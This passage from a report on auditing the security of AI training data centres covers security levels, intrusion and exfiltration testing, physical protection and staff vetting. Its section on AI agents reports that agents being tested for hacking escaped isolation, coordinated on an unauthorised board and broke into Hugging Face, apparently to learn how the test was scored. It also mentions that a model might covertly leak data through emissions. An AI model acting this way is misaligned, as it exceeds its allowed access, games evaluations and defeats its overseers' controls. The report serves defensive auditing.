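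RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop a state. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the pessimists are right, a company could spend heavily on SL5 and still have its model stolen. The weights are especially hard to protect because the company has to keep using them.

Private firms also lack some government powers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and Rosen wants the US government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist advice. Nevo proposes that the government own SL5 data centres and run them in partnership with companies.

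A defence can be useful even if the most capable states could eventually defeat it. If SL4 protection forces a state to use one of its few OC5 operations instead of a routine one, the state may choose another target.

Another objection is that formal levels confuse security with compliance. A company can follow every rule in a policy and still lose its model to an attack the policy did not cover. Companies may also replace an inconvenient measure, such as a fully isolated network, with a weaker one and declare the two equivalent. RAND recognises part of this problem, since it assumes that attackers have methods unknown to its experts and warns that a rigid framework can distract a company from its own specific weaknesses. The objection is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of SL4, but auditors can still use the levels to decide what kind of attack to simulate. A successful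 simulated attack would show that the site is below its claimed level, even if the site had followed every rule.

The premise about late upgrades is strongest for buildings and chips. Arnold points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. But a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a new model might not have to rebuild its training cluster, because it could move the model to a more secure site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could already use proven technology to build SL5 sites that only run finished models. Moving the model would not protect the checkpoints saved during training, and the proposed sites' fixed software and limited connections would make them unsuitable for most research.

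Opponents of higher levels also point to the cost. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars. Slower research might be an even greater burden for a company in a close race. According to Gupta, Rosen warned that isolated networks, stricter supply-chain controls and limits on staff access could delay improvements to models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides generally agreed that strong protection for research secrets was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense in particular cases. Nevo does not trust companies to make this decision alone, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and could fall behind rivals that spent less.

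The case for SL3 is therefore strong wherever developers keep the weights of their most capable models, and SL4 is a reasonable target for the largest clusters. The case for requiring SL5 at all of the largest clusters now is weaker, because it depends on a rare kind of attack and on defences that may not work. A sensible compromise is to build new sites with the features that are hardest to add later, and to postpone the measures that would slow research until there is a model that justifies them. This would still raise construction costs, and some of the money would be wasted if no such model appeared.

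### A site with one weak route

Suppose an auditor finds that the example site has SL4 protection against remote intrusion but only SL2 protection against a bribed technician. The site as a whole is then at SL2, and the two levels should not be averaged to SL3. RAND stresses that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. SL4 includes every SL3 measure, and the site lacks one of them, the insider-threat programme, so it meets neither level. Even the SL2 rating against a bribed technician is generous, because SL2 rests on the assumption that there are no hostile insiders.

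Suppose, using invented figures, that a state's hackers have a 5% chance of stealing the weights remotely and a bribed technician has a 60% chance. If the two chances are independent, an attacker who tries both has a 62% chance of success. Halving the remote risk would reduce this only to 61%, but halving the technician's chance would reduce it to about 34%. A crime syndicate with a budget of $1 million may also be able to afford the bribe, so a site that can keep out an intelligence agency's hackers could still lose its model to criminals.

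The auditor would need to find out what the technician can reach. If the site keeps the weights encrypted even while the accelerators use them, a stolen disk may be useless to the attacker and 60% may be too high. But if the technician can connect a device to the management network, the attacker may bypass many of the defences behind the site's SL4 rating against remote intrusion.

Different levels are easier to justify when they protect different things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research insights if it believes attackers are more interested in the weights. That reasoning does not apply to the example site, where the technician and the hackers want the same weights.

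## Testing resistance to computer intrusion

Once the auditor knows which attacker the site should withstand, they can test whether that attacker could reach and copy the models through the site's computer systems. The auditor finds every copy of the weights, traces who and what can read each one, and examines the management plane and its firmware. They then test the separation between tenants and the limits on outgoing data, before checking the logs and rehearsing the response to a theft.

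Most operators already hold a security certificate or report, so the auditor has to know how much of this testing it covers.

### What existing standards cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it must identify its risks, choose controls to reduce them and keep both under review. The company also decides which parts of its business to have certified, so an auditor should first check whether they include the training network.

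In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on one date, while for a Type 2 report it also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Each company describes its own controls, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have very different levels of protection.

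NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue is more detailed, with more than 1,000 controls and enhancements. A companion document sets baselines for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. FedRAMP High applies the high baseline, about 400 controls, to cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. An independent assessor tests those controls, which probably makes FedRAMP High the most demanding of the four. But it covers only the cloud service the government uses, and a developer may train its models on a different network.

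The Foundation for American Innovation included ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53 in its gap analysis. FedRAMP High draws on SP 800-53 and so probably shares its gaps. Besides the lack of inspection points inside the accelerator network, the foundation found that the standards do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, and that the industry has no common terms for events such as the manipulation of a checkpoint. An operator could therefore pass an assessment because nobody had listed the checkpoint storage as sensitive.

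The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and recording where the accelerator and management networks need a substitute for a standard control. NIST is already adapting the catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it announced its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, as Waters reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). The planned overlays cover uses such as generative AI, predictive AI and AI agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*. NIST also took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. These projects focus on AI systems and their uses, so an auditor of a training site would still have to extend them to the accelerators and their network.

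NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) comes closer. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, as a step towards guidelines for AI sites. The threats it covers include malicious firmware, tampered software libraries, hostile tenants and attacks on the links between sites. Its recommendations include stronger protection of the access zone, extensive logging, human approval of critical actions and "zero trust", under which the system checks every request as if it might be hostile, even one from inside.

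The draft does not give auditors a checklist of controls, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that there are no established standards for AI data centres. Comments closed on 25 September 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December.

The European standards body ETSI has published more specific requirements for AI computing platforms in TS 104 033. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the requirements prohibit remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine. They also require isolation between users of a shared accelerator, protected logs and a way to resume training after an attack. An auditor could turn several of these requirements directly into tests.

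### Reading, testing and attacking

Auditors can read documents, test individual controls or attack the live system. Reading network diagrams, access lists and earlier reports poses no risk to a running training job, but it mainly shows what the operator intended.

To test a control, the auditor tries to use it or get past it. For example, the auditor might log in with an ordinary tenant's account and try to open another customer's storage. Most such tests are harmless, but a scan can make an old management controller hang, and a firmware check may require a restart. Because one failed server can halt a training run, the operator should take the affected servers out of use before a risky test or wait for planned maintenance.

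A penetration test on the live system can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to check for, but it poses the greatest risk. Suppose the developer at the example site uses all 70,000 of its accelerators for one run, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 15 minutes to restart. A crash would waste an average of 15 minutes of work plus the restart, or half an hour. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the crash would cost $70,000.

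Unnoticed damage could be much worse. Guo and Tomlinson warn of "silent data corruption", in which a defective chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. A careless penetration test could have a similar effect, and the developer might be unable to tell whether the audit had harmed its model. Testers should therefore stop once they have proved that they can reach the weights, for instance by leaving a harmless marker file, and should not change or copy anything already there.

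Destructive attacks are safest to run on a few spare racks with the same settings as the rest of the cluster. But the spare racks will lack the forgotten accounts and temporary connections that build up on a working site, so the auditor should compare the spare racks' settings with those of the live machines and still carry out a limited attack on the live management network.

### The copies of the model and who can read them

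A site can hold dozens of copies of a model's weights. Besides the copies in the accelerators' memory and checkpoint storage, there may be others in backups, on servers that run the finished model, and on faulty disks awaiting disposal. The auditor asks the developer for an inventory of the copies, then compares it with the training software's record of saved checkpoints, the backup logs and a search of the storage systems. The weights' size makes them hard to overlook, although the software usually splits them among many files.

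A copy missing from the inventory counts as a failure, even if it is well protected, because nobody would know to check it after a break-in. On a shared site, this step needs the developer's cooperation, since the operator may have no right to look inside a tenant's storage.

The auditor then traces which people and programs have access to each copy, since programs also have accounts. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advised operators to catalogue these "non-human identities" and map their data flows from end to end.

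Permissions can combine to give someone access that an access list does not show. For example, a researcher may be unable to open the checkpoint storage directly but allowed to submit training jobs, which run under an account that can read everything there. The researcher could then submit a job that copies the weights. To find such routes, the auditor exports the permissions from every connected system, works out who can reach the weights indirectly, and tries a few of the routes with a test account. The cluster fails this test if an account can read the weights and nobody can explain why, or if a former employee's access still works.

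At the strictest sites, no one person should be able to copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that operations on the most protected models require two authorised people, for example by dividing a cryptographic key between them. An auditor can test this by asking one of them to attempt such an operation alone. Their draft standard also bans interactive programming on the machines that hold these weights, so that only tested and digitally signed code can run on them.

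### The management plane and firmware

The auditor tries to reach the management network from a machine in every other part of the site, including from a server the auditor has rented as an ordinary tenant. If a baseboard management controller responds to that server, the site fails the test, even if the controller requires a password. Guo and Tomlinson note that researchers have found controllers that leak login details or have insecure remote interfaces, so the password may not stop an attacker.

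With eight accelerators per server, the example site has 12,500 servers and at least as many controllers. Software can check all the controllers for default passwords and outdated firmware. Inspection by hand takes longer, so the auditor has to sample. If 1% of the controllers were faulty, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty controller. Sampling is less useful for passwords, because one shared password can expose every controller.

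The auditor also checks who can install new firmware. If one administrator can update every server without a second person's approval, an attacker who steals that administrator's login can do the same.

To verify firmware, the auditor compares a digital fingerprint of the installed version with the supplier's published one. But malicious firmware could report a false fingerprint. Attestation, a signed statement by a chip or server of its identity and of the software it runs, is meant to prevent this:

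1. A small component that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware takes a fingerprint of the firmware before it runs.
2. A checking computer sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key stored in its hardware.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old, valid answer. To test the process, the auditor can load unapproved firmware onto a server that is out of use. The cluster fails the test if the server can still join, which can happen if the operator collects attestations without acting on them.

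Thiergart and colleagues also want buyers to test a sample of new accelerators before accepting them. A chip should reject unsigned firmware, produce valid attestations and prevent the server's main processor from reading protected memory.

Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. Approved firmware can still contain flaws, and an attacker who steals a supplier's signing key could make malicious code appear approved. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak data, and Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They add that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, and that suppliers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks.

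A related technology, confidential computing, processes data in a protected part of the hardware that even the operator cannot read. RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5 when it is available, according to the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An auditor mainly needs to check whether the protection is switched on for the real training job, since a chip may support it without the developer using it.

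### Separation between tenants

To test whether customers are kept separate, the auditor can rent machines under two names and try to reach one account from the other. Small customers often share a physical server, and software keeps them apart. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker may break out of this software and reach the server itself.

Accelerator memory needs a separate test, because the system may not clear it properly when a job ends. The auditor fills the memory with a recognisable pattern under one account, ends the job, then looks for the pattern from a second account on the same accelerator. If any of the pattern remains, the system fails the test, because the next tenant could recover part of another customer's model in the same way.

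Guo and Tomlinson also cite research showing that an attack on GPU memory can alter a model and seriously reduce its accuracy. An auditor should not try this attack alongside a customer's job. It is safer to check whether the operator ever puts sensitive models on accelerators that several tenants share.

Bare-metal tenants rent a whole machine, so the danger is that they leave something harmful on it. The auditor can rent such a server, add a harmless extra account to its management controller, return the machine and then rent it again. If the account is still there, the operator is not resetting the controller between customers. The front company in the earlier example could have used the same gap to leave malicious firmware for the next tenant. The auditor should also examine the reset records of other recently returned servers, because staff may take extra care with a server they know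 an auditor has rented.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so a site can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data can leave. The time needed to copy a model is:

Copying time = size of the model in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

A model with one trillion one-byte parameters contains 8 × 10^12 bits. The table shows how long copying it would take at different speeds. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses each parameter to four bits, which usually makes a model slightly less accurate.

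| Outgoing limit | Full model | Compressed to four bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |

Stealing a terabyte of model weights would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second, which would give a security team more time to notice the theft and cut the connection. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting outgoing bandwidth with hardware around the machines that hold the weights, so that the limit still works if an attacker has taken over the software or if nobody detects the theft. They leave the exact limit open because it depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

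An auditor can rearrange the formula to judge whether a limit is low enough. If the operator needs up to 30 days to detect and stop a theft, the limit for this model should be no more than about 3.1 megabits per second, or half that if the thief can compress the model to half its size. The limit also has to apply to the whole site, because ten gateways limited to 10 megabits per second each would together let a thief copy the model out in 22 hours.

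A low limit is practical only if the site's legitimate output is small. AI models produce text in tokens (words or parts of words) of about four characters, or 32 bits, each, so 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 310,000 tokens per second. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, about 6,000 people could use the model at once. That capacity may be plenty for a developer's own researchers but far too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by sending only final results, without the model's intermediate reasoning.

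Backups are harder to handle because a full checkpoint includes the extra data needed to resume training and can be several times as large as the weights. A checkpoint five times as large as the weights would take about 46 days to send to another site at 10 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues propose that operators move this much data on encrypted disks, but the disks are another thing someone could steal.

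The limit doesn't usefully protect small secrets, because someone could send out a one-megabyte file of training code in less than a second. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, sabotaging the model from inside, or training an imitation on the model's ordinary answers.

SP 800-53 has a control that requires organisations to prevent unauthorised data transfers and to test whether they have succeeded. For this test, the auditor places a large file of random data near the checkpoint storage and tries to send it out by every available route, including the user gateway, the backup link, the management network and any service that reports faults to a supplier. The auditor measures how fast the file arrives outside and notes when the first alarm sounds. The site fails if the file arrives faster than the stated limit allows, if it leaves by a route that is not on the network diagram,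 or if one administrator alone could remove the limit. If the test uses links that the training job needs, it should run during maintenance.

### The strict end of the range

RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres divides the site into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. In a typical diode, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can reverse the flow. The site still has to return answers to its users, so an outgoing path remains. The parts communicate through protocols that engineers have mathematically proved correct. Components have only the features they need, which leaves an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

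This should also make an audit easier, because there are fewer connections to test and the auditor can check the proofs. But a proof shows only that a component matches its specification, and can't rule out a bribed employee or a mistake in the specification.

Because the software is fixed and physical access is restricted, developers could not quickly add a feature to the model, and an urgent repair might have to wait for authorised staff. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not present it as a model for ordinary commercial sites. It also advises interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests there is little operating experience to show how serious these drawbacks would be.

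### AI agents inside the cluster

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as writing and running programs. Developers increasingly use agents for research on the same clusters that hold their models, which gives the agents legitimate access to valuable systems. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count agents as insiders.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

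An auditor of the test environment should have checked whether the agents could communicate with each other, not just whether the documents described them as isolated. One way to check is to leave a marker in one agent's workspace and search for it from another. The auditor should also have checked which outside addresses the agents could reach, directly or through services they had permission to use. Any connection that the task did not require would have been a failure.

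An audit can also test whether the company would notice such an attack. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. An auditor could have measured this delay in advance by making an unauthorised but harmless connection from the test environment and waiting for someone to respond.

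On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies advise operators to assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. An agent should have access only to what its task requires, and it should connect only to a short list of approved addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies are particularly concerned about agents copying model weights or running a model without supervision.

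The practices also include steps that an auditor can test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes canaries, decoy items placed where an agent should never go, so that any contact raises an alarm. Before restarting agents after an incident, the operator should confirm that the monitoring, approved-address list and shutdown mechanism all work. The agencies also recommend working with outside auditors. They warn against using AI systems to test the defences if an unexpected action could harm a critical system, which would rule out using an AI agent to test a live training run.

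Incident rules may miss some of these cases. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The October practices add a separate category for agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, but it excludes agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. That distinction may matter for incident reports, but it matters little for the audit, because an agent that can reach the weights is dangerous in either case.

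Agents' experiments are therefore safest when run away from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would let a protected model design experiments but run the resulting code on confined machines elsewhere on the internal network.

### Logs, detection and rehearsal

By this stage, the auditor has tried dozens of forbidden actions and knows when each one took place. The operator's security team should be able to find them in its logs. The auditor counts how many actions left a record and how many raised an alarm, and measures how long a person took to respond. A log that an administrator can secretly delete is a failure, because an intruder with the same access could remove the evidence.

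No site can record everything in detail, least of all the traffic between accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic logging wherever data enters, moves or changes, but recognise that it must not slow the computing. A reasonable minimum is to log every access to checkpoint storage, every action on the management network and every outgoing connection. NIST may expand its log management guidance to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

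Logs may also have to show that nobody has altered a model. In a self-check, the cybersecurity training organisation SANS asks whether a company could prove that its files were intact or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. To prove it, the developer can record a signed fingerprint of every checkpoint when the training software saves it, and keep the fingerprints on a separate system. The auditor then chooses several old checkpoints and recalculates their fingerprints. Any mismatch needs an explanation. Matching fingerprints show that the files have not changed since the software saved them, but not that the training data was sound.

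The last step is to rehearse a theft with the people who would respond to one. The auditor might tell them that, at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an alarm shows an unusual flow of data from the checkpoint storage. Someone has to decide whether to cut the connection or stop the training run. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time complicates this decision. At the assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, stopping the developer's 70,000 accelerators would cost $140,000 an hour, so a junior employee may hesitate. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that shows what the team can isolate without interrupting normal work, and the consequences of doing nothing.

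The copying time determines how fast the response has to be. If outgoing data can leave at 10 gigabits per second, the connection has to close automatically, because a person would probably be too late. At 10 megabits per second, there is time to investigate before closing it. The rehearsal fails if nobody with the authority to act can be reached within the copying time, or if the operator and the developer each expect the other to act.

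A good rehearsal continues after the connection is closed. The team has to revoke the attacker's access, preserve evidence, work out which checkpoints may have been stolen, and find one that is safe to resume from. The latest checkpoint is not necessarily safe, because the intruder may have been inside for months. SANS also asks whether a company has practised handling two serious incidents in the same week, which would show whether the plan depends on a few people who would be needed for both. No response can retrieve stolen weights, so the auditor should judge the team more on how quickly it stopped the transfer than on how well it managed the aftermath.

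## Protecting the building, its staff and its power supply

Many computer defences do little to stop someone who can touch the machines. A person at a rack can plug a device into the management network, remove a disk or cut a cable. Physical security protects against unauthorised entry, tampering with equipment, eavesdropping on signals that leave the building, and sabotage, which can include attacks on power and water supplies outside the fence.

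In the US, data-centre owners mostly decide for themselves how much physical protection they want, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Two sites of the same size can therefore have very different protection, so an auditor has to inspect each one in person.

### The layers an intruder has to pass

The simplest inspection follows an intruder's route from the outside in. At the perimeter, the auditor looks for unlit stretches of fence, places where someone could climb over from a parked lorry, and cable ducts wide enough to crawl through.

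The main question at the entrances is whether one badge can admit two people. Thiergart and colleagues call for a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, at every entrance to the most protected areas, with sensors that detect a second person. The auditor can test a mantrap by trying to enter with a borrowed employee badge or by walking in close behind an employee. The loading dock needs a separate check because a server rack does not fit through a mantrap.

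In the data hall, the auditor checks that the walls continue above the ceiling panels and below the raised floor. On a shared site, some potential attackers are allowed in the hall. The front company in the earlier example rents floor space, so its technicians can walk through the gate and the doors with valid badges. The locked cage around the large developer's racks may be the first barrier that would stop them.

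The auditor opens a rack door without warning staff and times the response, then plugs a harmless device into an unused network port to see whether anyone notices.

The last layer is the equipment that supplies power and cooling. Simple networked controllers run the cooling, the fire suppression and often the door locks. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that an attacker who took over such systems could essentially shut down all the computers. The auditor should trace every remote connection maintenance companies use, and check that a login for the cooling pumps cannot also open doors or reach the management plane.

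### The timing test

High-security sites such as nuclear plants assess these layers together by comparing how long an intruder would need to finish after the first alarm with how long the guards would need to arrive. The protection works only if the guards arrive before the intruder finishes.

Suppose an intruder at the example site needs 90 seconds to get from the fence to the building, 240 seconds to break through the doors and 120 seconds at the rack. The whole attack takes 450 seconds. The guards arrive 300 seconds after the first alarm.

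| First alarm | Time the intruder still needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the fence, as the intruder crosses it | 450 seconds | Guards arrive with 150 seconds to spare |
| At the outer door, as the intruder starts to force it | 360 seconds | Guards arrive with 60 seconds to spare |
| At the hall door, once it is open | 120 seconds | Guards arrive 180 seconds too late |

An alarm can stop the attack only if it goes off within 150 seconds of the intruder crossing the fence. A later alarm may still help the police.

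The calculation also shows which improvements are worth buying. If the only alarm is on the hall door, a stronger fence does not help, because it delays the intruder before the alarm goes off. A steel cage that takes another 200 seconds to cut open would help, because the intruder would then need 320 seconds after the alarm.

If the fence sensor detects 90% of intruders and the outer-door sensor independently detects 80%, there is a 98% chance that the guards are alerted in time. If the guards take 400 seconds to arrive at night, the outer-door alarm comes too late and the chance falls to 90%. An auditor should time the guards on several shifts and include the minute or so that someone spends checking a camera before sending them.

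That minute can be the weakest part of the system. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. The site would have passed the timing test on paper, and its sensors detected the protesters, but the US Energy Department's inspector general found that guards were used to false alarms and that an important camera had been broken for months.

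When an attack counts as finished depends on the type of attack. A saboteur finishes once the equipment is damaged, while a thief carrying servers still has to get out, so the guards have more time. Someone who plants a listening device may finish before the guards arrive, but the guards can still find the device if they search the hall afterwards. The test does not cover an employee who enters with a valid badge and sets off no alarm.

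### Power, cooling and water

A saboteur may be able to damage the power supply without entering the building. In April 2013, unknown gunmen fired from outside the fence of the Metcalf substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. An auditor of the example site would check whether its power lines all run through one substation and whether the transformers are clearly visible from outside the fence.

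Full protection against such a loss is expensive. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the US policy institute American Security Project, explains that a fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware. This may make sense for a service that hospitals rely on, but a training run can resume from a checkpoint. At the earlier price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a two-day power cut would cost the developer at the example site about $6.7 million in lost computing, while a second cluster would cost billions.

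Security equipment needs backup power, because a thief might cut the power to disable the cameras. Some electric locks also release when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds, so that people can escape. The auditor should trigger both events during planned maintenance and see which doors open. A door that has to open for safety needs a guard or a separate alarm.

Water is harder for an operator to protect. A large data centre can use up to five million gallons a day, according to the American Security Project, and often buys it from a small public utility with few IT staff. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation. A site auditor has no right to inspect the utility, but can check how many hours of cooling the site has in reserve and whether the machines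 shut down safely before they overheat.

An attacker could also use the cluster to disrupt the electricity grid. The American Security Project warns that someone who controls the scheduling of computing jobs could make one site's demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which might cause failures across the local grid. The developer's 70,000 accelerators at the example site draw about 105 megawatts, so stopping all their work at once could come close to that figure. The auditor should find out who can cause such a swing, and whether separate equipment limits how fast the site's demand can change.

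### Rooms built to hold secrets

The US government has detailed rules for protecting rooms used for some of the most sensitive classified intelligence from spies. These rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), in force since 2010, and its technical standards. Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their SL5 draft on them, but apply them to the model's weights and other secrets instead of classified information.

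Every machine with network access to those secrets would have to be in a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with sound insulation against eavesdropping and no windows unless safety rules require them. Motion sensors cover the interior, and wireless devices are forbidden. Cables carrying traffic out of the zone from the most protected machines run through hardened, alarmed conduits.

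ICD 705 requires guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and within five minutes if they are in the open. Running servers are more like secrets in the open, because no one can lock a working cluster in a safe. The guards in the example take 300 seconds, which is exactly the five-minute limit. If they took the full 15 minutes, they would arrive too late even after an alarm at the fence.

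A Red Zone also has to block emanations, which are leaking signals such as faint radio waves and changes in the current on a power line. The US government calls the study of these signals and the defences against them TEMPEST. The SL5 draft requires radio shielding around the zone and equipment that smooths its power supply.

The machines that hold the most protected weights would also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for the shielding: an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the machines' emissions to send information out. They have not settled whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. The answer could greatly affect the cost, because every cable and cooling pipe entering a shielded rack is a possible leak.

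ICD 705 was not written for a hall that must remove 150 megawatts of heat, and the draft acknowledges that AI data centres may need an updated version. It also allows the company's own security chief to approve the facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. An outside auditor would be an improvement if they had the equipment and expertise to measure leaking signals.

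### Staff and contractors

The people who work at a site have the best opportunity to harm it. The American Security Project found no federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centres. Sites that host federal systems have to follow FedRAMP's physical security rules, but most private sites do not.

The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees accept stricter duties at higher levels, such as reporting their foreign contacts at SenL-3 and their travel at SenL-4.

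Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers' engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort who stays with them throughout, and the company logs everything they do. The two-person rule makes it harder for a bribed technician, like the one in the earlier example, to act alone, though two people can still conspire.

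If work inside the zone continues around the clock, the rule requires 336 staff hours a week for two people at a time, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. Because hardware fails so often, several repair teams may be waiting for escorts at once. A tired escort who looks at a phone while a contractor works behind a rack provides little protection. An auditor can compare the repair records with the escort logs and camera footage to find visits where one escort supposedly watched two places at once.

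Contractors are harder to vet because another company hires them. Salute, which supplies security guards and other staff, serves 80% of data-centre operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government. A weakness in such a company's hiring could affect many sites. The auditor should randomly sample active badges and ask for each holder's identity check, employer and reason for access. Any badge that still works after its holder has left is a clear failure.

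Identity checks are necessary because an applicant may be using the identity of someone with a clean record. In written evidence to a US House subcommittee, Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported that North Korean agents had entered large American companies by stealing identities and posing as IT workers. Meeting a worker in person makes impersonation harder, but someone who manages the door locks remotely may never visit the site.

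The law limits how a private company can screen people. In the US, an employer needs written permission before it buys a background report, and most private employers cannot require a lie-detector test. Rejecting applicants because of their citizenship is generally illegal unless a law or government contract requires it. In Illinois, a company needs written consent before it collects fingerprints or face scans, a rule that can apply to biometric locks. European data-protection law restricts the use of criminal records.

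Private employers can't search intelligence files, which limits what they can learn without government help. Thiergart and colleagues do not resolve how to screen foreign citizens or how much monitoring states such as California and Illinois would permit. Even where the law allows more, there is a case for restraint, because constant monitoring can drive away good employees, and staff may hide debts or foreign contacts if they expect to lose their jobs for reporting them. An auditor should check that the company applies its vetting rules consistently and lawfully, without reading more personal files than the audit sample requires.

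### The drone strikes in the Gulf

Fences and vetting could not have prevented the damage to three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in March 2026, when Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. AWS first reported that objects had hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and caused sparks and fire. On 2 March it attributed the damage to drones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE, and another had struck close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it.

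Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes an AWS statement that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

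AWS announced in September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a status update that Reuters obtained (Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026)). Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the second failure, as AWS had advised.

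These reports concern general cloud services, so they are indirect evidence about training clusters, but they show that a state at war may treat a commercial data centre as a target. According to Montgomery, Iran claimed it wanted to identify the centres' role in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence activities.

The US House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection discussed the Gulf strikes on 29 April 2026. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that under the current system it is unclear which federal agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Montgomery proposed a new category of critical infrastructure for data centres and cloud companies, and two of the other three witnesses also favoured special arrangements. Montgomery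 thinks Russia and China are more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles against the US homeland, so the Gulf strikes are a poor guide to the most likely attack on an American site.

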